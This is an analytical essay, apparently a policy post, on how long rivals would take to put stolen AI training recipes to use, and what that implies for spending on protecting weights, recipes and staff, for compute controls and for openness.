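In all three examples, the leader took 14 months from the start of research to the finished model. Repeating the work takes two months of staff time and, on the leader's chips, four months of computing. Pretraining takes three of those four months, the low end of the three to four months that gw gives as the usual outside estimate for the largest runs.

The state-backed lab has engineers who have trained smaller models, and a tenth as many chips as the leader. The leader used a fifth of its chips for the training run and the lab commits all of its own, so the lab has half as many chips on the run as the leader did. The technology company has as many chips as the leader but few people who have trained a large model. The start-up's founders used to work for the leader, and they have to raise money, rent chips and reconstruct the recipe from memory before they can begin.

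The table gives central values in months, with ranges in brackets. The ranges for the tacit delay are calculated with the computing time fixed at its central value.

| Illustration | State-backed lab | Technology company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 0 | 0 | 5 (2–10) |
| Staff work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leader's chips on the job ÷ rival's | 2 (1–4) | 1 (0.75–1.5) | 2 (1–4) |
| Computing time | 8 (4–16) | 4 (3–6) | 8 (4–16) |
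| **Experienced team's time** | 10 (6–18) | 6 (5–8) | 15 (10–24) |
| Extra staff work | 1 (0–2) | 2 (0–3) | 0.5 (0–1) |
| Share of computing wasted | 20% (0–50%) | 50% (0–100%) | 5% (0–25%) |
| **Tacit delay** | 2.6 (0–6) | 4 (0–7) | 0.9 (0–3) |
| **Total** | 13 (8–21) | 10 (6–14) | 16 (11–26) |
| Rediscovery time | 11 (8–16) | 16 (10–23) | 24 (12–36) |

Computing takes up eight of the state-backed lab's 13 months. The lab can't quickly fix its computing shortage by building a data centre, because a gigawatt one takes about two years, according to Epoch AI. It could shorten the training run by adding newly bought chips partway through, which Epoch thinks is possible with some engineering effort.

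The lab's rediscovery time comes from scaling01's forecasts of when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, counted from the day Anthropic's staff could use it. At the central values, the lab would match the model two months sooner by ignoring the recipe. This limits its absorption time to 11 months and cuts its tacit delay from 2.6 months to about one. It would probably do better still by using the stolen methods in its own next model instead of repeating the leader's training run.

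A stolen recipe can be slower than no recipe because it is fixed on the day of the theft, while everyone else's methods continue to improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At 16-fold, it halves every three months. The lab's experienced counterpart could wait three months, do four months of computing instead of eight, and finish in nine months instead of ten. At the older estimate of threefold a year, halving takes over seven months, and waiting would delay the finish. A reader replying to the post on LessWrong disputed the 2025 estimate, arguing that it depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were trained with a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient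 methods.

For the technology company, the delay from missing unwritten skill is as long as the computing time and accounts for most of the uncertainty. The ends of its range come from Meta and xAI, whose lags could include zero to seven months of this delay. By Mansfield's average, an imitator without the recipe would need just under ten months here. Ten months is therefore a little high for a rival that stole the recipe, and the lower half of the range is more likely than the upper half.

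The start-up has the shortest tacit delay but the longest total delay, because money, chips and organisation account for 13 of its 16 months. Its founders still lack some of the skill, since few people at a large lab work on every part of a model. The rediscovery range runs from Thinking Machines, which had no frontier model a year after its main funding, to Anthropic, which took about three years. Neither is an exact comparison. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune Inkling, so even a company with many experienced people had some outside help.

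### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the technology company hires a team that has worked together at the leader. Extra staff work falls from two months to half a month, and wasted computing falls from 50% to 20%. This cuts the tacit delay from 4 months to 1.3 and the total delay from 10 months to about 7 (range 6 to 10). But if the company waits three months for the recruits before it starts, it loses the whole gain, so it should start at once and let the recruits take over when they arrive. Recruits would help the state-backed lab much less, because they could remove at most 2.6 of its 13 months.

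The supply of useful recruits could also shrink. In Dean's forecast, about 2,000 employees of the leading American company have broad access to its recent secrets through 2026. The company then restricts access to about 200 people, and later 100. Employees who see only one part of the work can bring a rival only the skills for that part.

AI agents might supply some of the skill instead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A thief with a complete recipe mostly needs the engineering, and agents already do a lot of that at Anthropic. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that agents more than double a researcher's output, based on an eightfold rise in the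 code that contributors merge each day. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about twofold and fourfold, both from reports that advise great caution.

If agents double the speed of all staff work, an experienced team needs five months and the technology company needs eight (range 5 to 11). If they quadruple it, the company needs seven (range 4 to 10). Six of those seven months are computing time, including two lost to failed runs. To save much more time, agents would have to prevent failed runs, but METR warns that agents may do well on textbook training problems without being able to improve a highly optimised frontier method.

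A new training paradigm halfway through doesn't change the absorption time, because the target capability is fixed, but it does make that capability less worth reaching. If the company gives up after five months and steals the new recipe, it starts again with a method that hardly anyone outside the leader has practised. If extra staff work now takes three months and the company wastes as much computing as the job requires, the new tacit delay is seven months (say 4 to 12), and the company finishes about 18 months after the first theft (range 15 to 23). Some of its earlier work would probably carry over and shorten that total.

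The leader's further progress doesn't change the absorption time either, but it determines how far behind the company is when it finishes. After ten months, the company has a model at least ten months old. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the leader would be almost 12 points ahead after ten months, and 7 to 16 points ahead over the range of 6 to 14 months. At the recent rate that Cotra and Denain measured for OpenAI, the leader's pretraining loss would also fall by another 0.13 in those ten months.

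### Common errors

An analyst will overestimate tacit delay if they count the effect of a chip shortage as a lack of skill. The state-backed lab takes about 6.6 months longer than an experienced team with the leader's chips, but only 2.6 of those months are tacit delay. To check for this error, the analyst can re-estimate the experienced team's time using the rival's chips. Any part of the gap that disappears was due to the chip shortage.

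**Studying only rivals that succeeded** can make the delay look too short. A set of cases that all have an end date is a warning sign. Suppose three rivals took 8, 9 and 12 months, and two others are still trying after 18. The median of the three successes is 9 months, but the median of all five is 12. scaling01 acknowledges a similar bias in looking at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, whose risky bets may simply have paid off.

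**Measuring a rival's delay from public release** makes the rival look too fast, sometimes faster than any training run could be. If a thief took the recipe at the start of a seven-month wait before release, like GPT-4's, and needed ten months to use it, outsiders would see the rival catch up in three months.

A rival's lag can vary widely between abilities, so matching a leading model on many benchmarks doesn't show that it has caught up in every ability. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on people's preferences, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's supposed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long documents, cyberattacks or serious mathematics.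 Kimi K3 was well behind on cyberattacks and hard mathematics.

An analyst can count training time twice by treating a published catch-up time as the tacit delay and then adding the experienced team's time to it. For example, DeepSeek's four months from o1 to R1 already include training, so adding the three months that Epoch AI allows for a new run would give seven months for something that took four. One way to check for this mistake is to do the same calculation for an experienced team. Its tacit delay should be zero, and if it is three months, the analyst has probably counted a training run twice.

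## What the delay means for security priorities

An AI company deciding how much to spend on protecting its recipes needs to know how fast a rival would catch up, but "fast" can mean two things with opposite implications. If the rival would quickly absorb a stolen recipe, the theft helps it a lot and the recipe is worth protecting. If the rival would soon reach the same capability without the recipe, the theft hardly helps it. The gain is the difference between the two times, which the first section called the time saved by the recipe:

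gain from theft = rediscovery time − absorption time

If absorption would take longer than rediscovery, the gain is zero, because the rival can ignore the recipe.

### When protection is worth its cost

Suppose a company can lower the chance of a theft from 50% to 20%, but the extra restrictions slow its research by 5% for a year. The company loses 0.6 months of progress, and the expected benefit is 30% of whatever the rival would have gained from the theft.

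| Rediscovery time | Absorption time | Gain from theft | Expected benefit of protection | Cost | Does protection pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1.8 months | 0.6 months | Yes |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 0.3 months | 0.6 months | No |
| 9 months | 8 months | 1 month | 0.3 months | 0.6 months | No |

A manager who hears that a rival could catch up in three or four months should therefore ask whether that is with the recipe or without it. The smallest gain that justifies a year of restrictions is:

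break-even gain = 12 months × slowdown ÷ reduction in the chance of theft

Here it is two months. Of the three invented rivals in the previous section, the technology company would gain six months from a theft and the start-up eight, so protecting against either would be worthwhile. The state-backed lab would gain nothing, because it was better off ignoring the recipe.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes a similar point about publishing research that people could misuse. The people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A rival can leave that zone by becoming less capable or more capable.

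Each extra month of tacit delay reduces the time a rival gains by stealing a recipe by one month, as long as rediscovery time stays the same. But a rival that is bad at training models would probably also be slow to rediscover the recipe. If inexperience adds three months to both the tacit delay and the rediscovery time, the gain doesn't change. However, a team that works out a method itself learns to run it along the way, so at least some of the tacit delay should affect only the thief.

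The calculation treats a month lost by the company as equal to a month gained by the thief. This understates the downside of protection for a company with many competitors, because the slowdown sets it back against all of them, while the theft helps only one. A government worried about one foreign rival might instead give more weight to the thief's gain.

Uncertainty makes protection more worthwhile than central estimates suggest, because a thief's gain can't fall below zero. Suppose a rival would need eight months without the recipe and is equally likely to need three months or 13 with it. The rival would gain five months in the first case and nothing in the second, for an average gain of 2.5 months, which is enough to justify the restrictions. Using only the average time with the recipe, which is also eight months, would imply no gain.

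### How quickly a secret loses its value

The shelf life of a secret is how long it keeps its value. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a secret can lose its value because someone else discovers it or because something better replaces it, and this can take anything from weeks to years. The thief's gain shrinks throughout that time. If the rival has been working on the problem since the leader solved it, then:

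gain from a later theft = rediscovery time − age of the secret − absorption time

The recipe is worth stealing for six months if a rival's times are nine and three months, but for only one month if they are four and three months or nine and eight.

A company could therefore restrict access to a recipe only while it is new. One month of restrictions would lose 0.05 months of progress and save up to 0.3, even against the two rivals for which a full year of restrictions lost more than it saved. But a leading lab is always producing new results, so its restrictions become permanent unless it can restrict a few at a time and relax the rules on older ones.

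### When secrets leak continuously

A rival with steady access to a lab's files gets each new recipe as the lab writes it. The rival stays roughly one absorption time behind, so the first rival in the table would be three months behind instead of nine. If it can work on only one recipe at a time, its lag varies between three and six months, because the leader keeps improving while the rival absorbs each recipe. The rival also practices on every recipe, so its tacit delay should shrink.

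Security has to be very good to achieve much against a steady leak. Partial protection helps much less than it would against a single theft, because the files a thief misses one month are mostly still there the next. Suppose a thief has been getting a complete copy every month, and better security makes each attempt fail 30% of the time. On average, the thief's newest copy is only about 0.4 months older than before, which is less than the 0.6 months lost to the security measures each year. If 90% of attempts failed, the average lag would grow by about four months, out of a possible six.

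Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of agreements to pause AI development, treats leakage as a constant flow:

follower's progress per month = its own research + a fixed fraction of its gap with the leader

Gan sets the fraction at about 11%, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. With Gan's numbers, halving the flow would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and stopping the flow would lengthen it to about 20.

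The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, not measurements. The flow also represents every way that ideas spread, including publication. Better security can't stop all of them, so the 20 months is an upper limit on what it could achieve in this model.

### RAND's five levels of protection

The RAND study describes what it would take to protect a lab's methods, which it calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts rated what attackers with different resources could do and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or too strong, then settled on five insight security levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

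| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with $1,000 and a few days | Basic security | Minimal |
| 2 | A professional with $10,000 and a few weeks | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million and several months, or an insider | Formal compartments, staff screening and monitoring | Noticeable |
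| 4 | 100 specialists with $10 million and a year | Separate encryption for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work | Likely to change how the company operates |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with $1 billion and several years | Isolated buildings, no remote work on protected insights, on-site housing | Severe, since security comes before keeping work going |

Even level 5 comes with a weaker promise than the others: a company could only plausibly claim that it would stop most such attacks.

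The study illustrates the levels with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a new recipe depends on it. At level 1, she can open the recipe and read it. At level 2, she asks her manager and gets a summary from the team that wrote the recipe. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and the company marks her copy so it can trace a leak. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see the technical content.

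These restrictions could also make it harder for the leader's own staff to pass on tacit skill. Engineers learn to recognise a failing run by working beside someone who has seen one before, and strict compartments separate them from many of the people they could learn from. The company might therefore lose more than the time its staff spend on approvals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the harm to research in words, not percentages, and only one of their experts listed AI research as a specialty, so their study doesn't provide a slowdown figure for the break-even formula.

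The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the importance of compartments and staff, but they disagreed about the top levels. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical security essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money. Both sides generally accepted that the threat and the costs were real, but they disagreed about whether the insights were valuable enough to justify the costs.

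The RAND team deliberately takes no position on which insights companies should protect and which they should share, and leaves companies to judge for themselves. It tells them to consider, among other factors, how likely others are to discover the insight independently, which is essentially the same consideration as rediscovery time.

A company has to make that judgement early, because secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks can take years to set up, and the top levels might need government help. If a lab waits until it has a recipe that justifies level 5, it will be too late to start building the facility.

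Under the study's scheme, a company can also choose different security levels for its insights and its model weights, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That combination would be sensible against most of the rivals in this section.

### One kilobyte and two terabytes

The main reason to set separate security targets for weights and secrets is that weights take up far more data. Dean's security supplement to *AI 2027* defines a set of levels for each, based on an earlier RAND scale. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its best model within two months. To reach the same level for secrets, it must have a 95% chance of keeping that attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes its staff produced in the past month.

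Dean compares one kilobyte, about 170 words, with two terabytes a month for stealing a model. Dean puts the ratio at around a million, but it is about two billion. Companies can watch for a two-terabyte transfer and limit the speed of connections out of a data centre, but neither precaution would stop someone from sending a paragraph. In Dean's forecast, the leading American company doesn't reach the top security level for secrets until 2028, and only after drastically reducing the number of people with access.

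A complete recipe is between the two in size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 25,000 lines would be one megabyte, a thousand times the size of Dean's secret but a two-millionth the size of the model. Size therefore protects the weights far better than it protects the recipe.

Dean's measure also doesn't account for how easy a secret is to use. A kilobyte describing a better setting might help an experienced rival within days, while one from the middle of an unfamiliar reinforcement learning system might be useless without the rest of the system and someone who knows how to run it.

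### Weights, recipes, staff and distillation

A company with a limited security budget has to choose between protecting weights, protecting recipes, keeping its staff and limiting distillation. The best choice depends partly on the tacit delay. The table uses invented numbers to compare two rivals. Each would need nine months without any help, and an experienced team with the recipe would need three. One rival has no tacit delay and the other has a delay of five months. Either could match the leader in five months by distillation. The table also assumes that a rival can start running a stolen model immediately.

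| What the rival has | Time to match, no tacit delay | Time to match, five-month tacit delay |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 9 months | 9 months |
| The leader's outputs, for distillation | 5 months | 5 months |
| The recipe | 3 months | 8 months |
| The recipe and experienced recruits | 3 months | 3 months |
| The weights | Immediately | Immediately |

Model weights deserve protection in both cases, because a thief who has the finished model doesn't need the skill to train it. Reducing the chance of theft by 30 percentage points would add 2.7 months to the expected delay here, and 1.2 months against a rival that could rediscover the capability in four months. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that people broadly consider the weights of frontier models the highest priority for protection, and that a thief can modify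 a stolen model and build on it.

Protecting weights should also slow research less than protecting algorithmic secrets. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage observes that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even among a lab's own researchers, who can use the model through controlled software. Brundage expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember a secret and pass it on in a sentence or two.

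The main argument against protecting weights first is that stealing them provides only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief can apply a good method to every model it trains afterwards, which makes some insights more valuable than any single model. This matters most if the thief has enough skill to use the method. *AI 2027* assumes that a stolen model could speed up research, in which case the weights would also help the thief build its next model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies can't stop states from stealing weights, no country is likely to gain a huge lead, provided its competitors are skilled enough to use and improve what they steal.

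Recipes are worth protecting from the rival with no tacit delay, which would gain six months from them, while the rival with a long one would gain only a month. A company that expects most of its competitors to have a long tacit delay could reasonably stop at RAND's level 2 and spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

**Keeping staff** matters most when the tacit delay is long. In the table, experienced recruits save the less skilled rival five months if it already has the recipe. They save the more skilled rival nothing, though they might still bring secrets. Retention and secrecy can conflict. Brundage warns that researchers may leave for a competitor if security becomes too annoying, and DeepMind's publication limits may have had that effect. Toner wants clearer law on vetting and monitoring staff, but wants companies to target these measures carefully because American AI depends heavily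 on foreign researchers.

Limiting distillation is more useful against an unskilled rival than against a skilled one. A rival will take the fastest route open to it, so the value of closing one route depends on which others are still open.

| What the company blocks | Time to match, no tacit delay | Time to match, five-month tacit delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 months | 5 months |
| Theft of the recipe only | 5 months | 5 months |
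| Distillation only | 3 months | 8 months |
| Both | 9 months | 9 months |

If the rival has no tacit delay, the company should protect the recipe first, because stopping distillation alone adds no time. If the tacit delay is five months, stopping distillation alone adds three months, while protecting the recipe alone adds none. Doing both adds more time than the two separate effects combined. The table may overstate how much distillation helps the rival, because a distilled model might match the original on tests but not more broadly.

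No company can block distillation completely while selling access to its models. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. Stricter checks would also catch legitimate customers. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She warns that focusing on it too much could take resources away from defending against more important threats.

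Safety concerns may also end up limiting distillation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees doubt the companies can safely release their strongest models. If the companies keep those models internal, rivals can't train on their outputs. Rediscovery would take longer, and the recipes behind the models would be more valuable to a thief.

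### The case for strict secrecy

The best-known argument for strict secrecy is Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays on the race to build superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead in algorithms by default if they could keep their methods secret. He estimated that this lead would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, or two to four years of work at the rate of progress he assumed, about threefold a year. He also predicted that labs would soon invent a new approach that rivals couldn't do without, and that important breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

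If those premises are right, strict secrecy is easily worth the slowdown it causes. Aschenbrenner considered a 10% slowdown, which loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If security reduces the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, it breaks even when a theft would save the rival four months, far less than two years. Aschenbrenner accepted that one company might lose out by slowing down alone, but argued that the country would benefit if every lab slowed down, because keeping an edge at 90% speed is better than having no edge.

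That comparison leaves out the time a rival needs to get what it steals working. If a rival steals everything as soon as it exists but needs three months to get it working, the leader keeps a three-month edge. If the rival needs eight months, the leader keeps most of the nine-month edge it would have had with perfect secrecy. The argument for strict secrecy is therefore strongest when the tacit delay is short.

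Later events also suggest that rediscovery was quicker than Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted in his essays that leading American labs would pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked, but DeepSeek released a reasoning model about four months after o1, and open-weight models have since stayed within months of the frontier. Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets did leak. Nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to know how much of the progress came from leaks and how much from rediscovery.

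Aschenbrenner's claim that secrecy is practical has held up better. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of a particular breakthrough. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also acknowledges that smaller developers might catch up much more slowly if leading companies kept their improvements secret.

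More recent advocates combine secrecy with outside oversight. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that the government should help companies protect their unreleased models and also require them to disclose more about what those models can do. It also argues that companies won't spend enough on security by themselves because the top level of protection is very expensive, fixing shared software helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it, and a company that waits for a theft before investing may be too late.

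Brundage objects that security could slow research by much more than 10%. A company can't survive measures that slow its research by 50%, for example, or that make its researchers leave. By the break-even formula, measures that slowed research by 50% and cut the chance of theft by 30 points would require a gain of 20 months. Even if they cut the chance of theft from 100% to zero, the gain would have to be six months.

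### The case for controlling compute first

If rivals lack chips more than they lack knowledge, governments should concentrate on chips. Cottier's ranking of compute as the main barrier to building a model like GPT-3 suggests that chips are the scarcer resource. So does a newer statistical study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which attributes 80% to 90% of frontier performance on one set of test questions to the amount of computing used in training. Effects specific to a company explain only 14% to 18% of the differences in performance between models. But the paper also finds that some developers of smaller models are up to 61 times more efficient than others, so methods matter a great deal to a rival that can't carry out the largest training runs.

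Compute also matters a lot in Gan's model. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but with the leader's compute it would need only 4.4 months. That saves more than seven months, about as much time as stopping all leakage would add.

Secrecy still matters under chip controls, which can make training recipes more worth stealing. Researchers need compute for experiments (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025), and a thief can skip most of those experiments. Suppose a chip shortage lengthens the time a rival needs to rediscover a recipe from nine months to 15, but lengthens the time it needs to absorb a stolen one only from three months to five. Theft then saves the rival ten months instead of six, even though the shortage slows it down either way.

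A severe chip shortage gives a rival less reason to steal training recipes. The state-backed lab, for example, had too few chips to repeat the leader's run in a reasonable time. A moderate shortage increases the incentive to steal, so a government that imposes moderate chip controls should expect more attempts and should help companies prepare for them.

### The case for openness

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice that a model is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argues this in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that if a company builds human-level AI in secret, only a few dozen people will be responsible for checking whether it is trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and could have enormous power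 if the system worked as intended.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was harmful because it would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway. Foreign spies would probably learn about the project even if the public didn't, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project. Publishing a model's capabilities would then tell a foreign government little it didn't already know. A company that isn't spying might learn more, as OpenAI's competitors did when they saw from o1 that its reasoning method worked.

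Under the proposed compromise, the company would keep the weights closed but publish what its best internal models can do and why it thinks they are safe. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. Kokotajlo estimates that this would put ten to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. It would also give a rival many more chances to collect outputs for distillation, which the monitoring would have to prevent.

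Toner argues that most of what the public and governments need to know overlaps little with trade secrets. Test results, a model's intended goals and the company's reasons for thinking it is safe don't reveal how to build the model. A company could therefore protect its training recipe at RAND's security level 3 or 4 and still publish all three.

Research on making models safe is harder to separate from research on making them useful. One of RAND's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models better behaved and much more useful. A rival that got it early could have improved every later model it trained, but safety researchers elsewhere also needed it.

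Shevlane and Dafoe give a reason to be cautious about publishing such work. Computer security experts often publish software flaws because the developer can usually fix them within weeks, but many ways of misusing AI have no easy fix. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect openness to improve security less in AI than in software, though they set aside its other benefits, such as faster science. They also describe a case in which secrecy achieved little. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, but two master's students built and published their own version.

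A lab could first share a safety method privately with outside researchers, then publish it once publication would no longer help a rival catch up. If a rival would need nine months to rediscover the method but only three to absorb it once published, the lab could publish after six months. If rediscovery would take four months instead of nine, the lab could publish after one.
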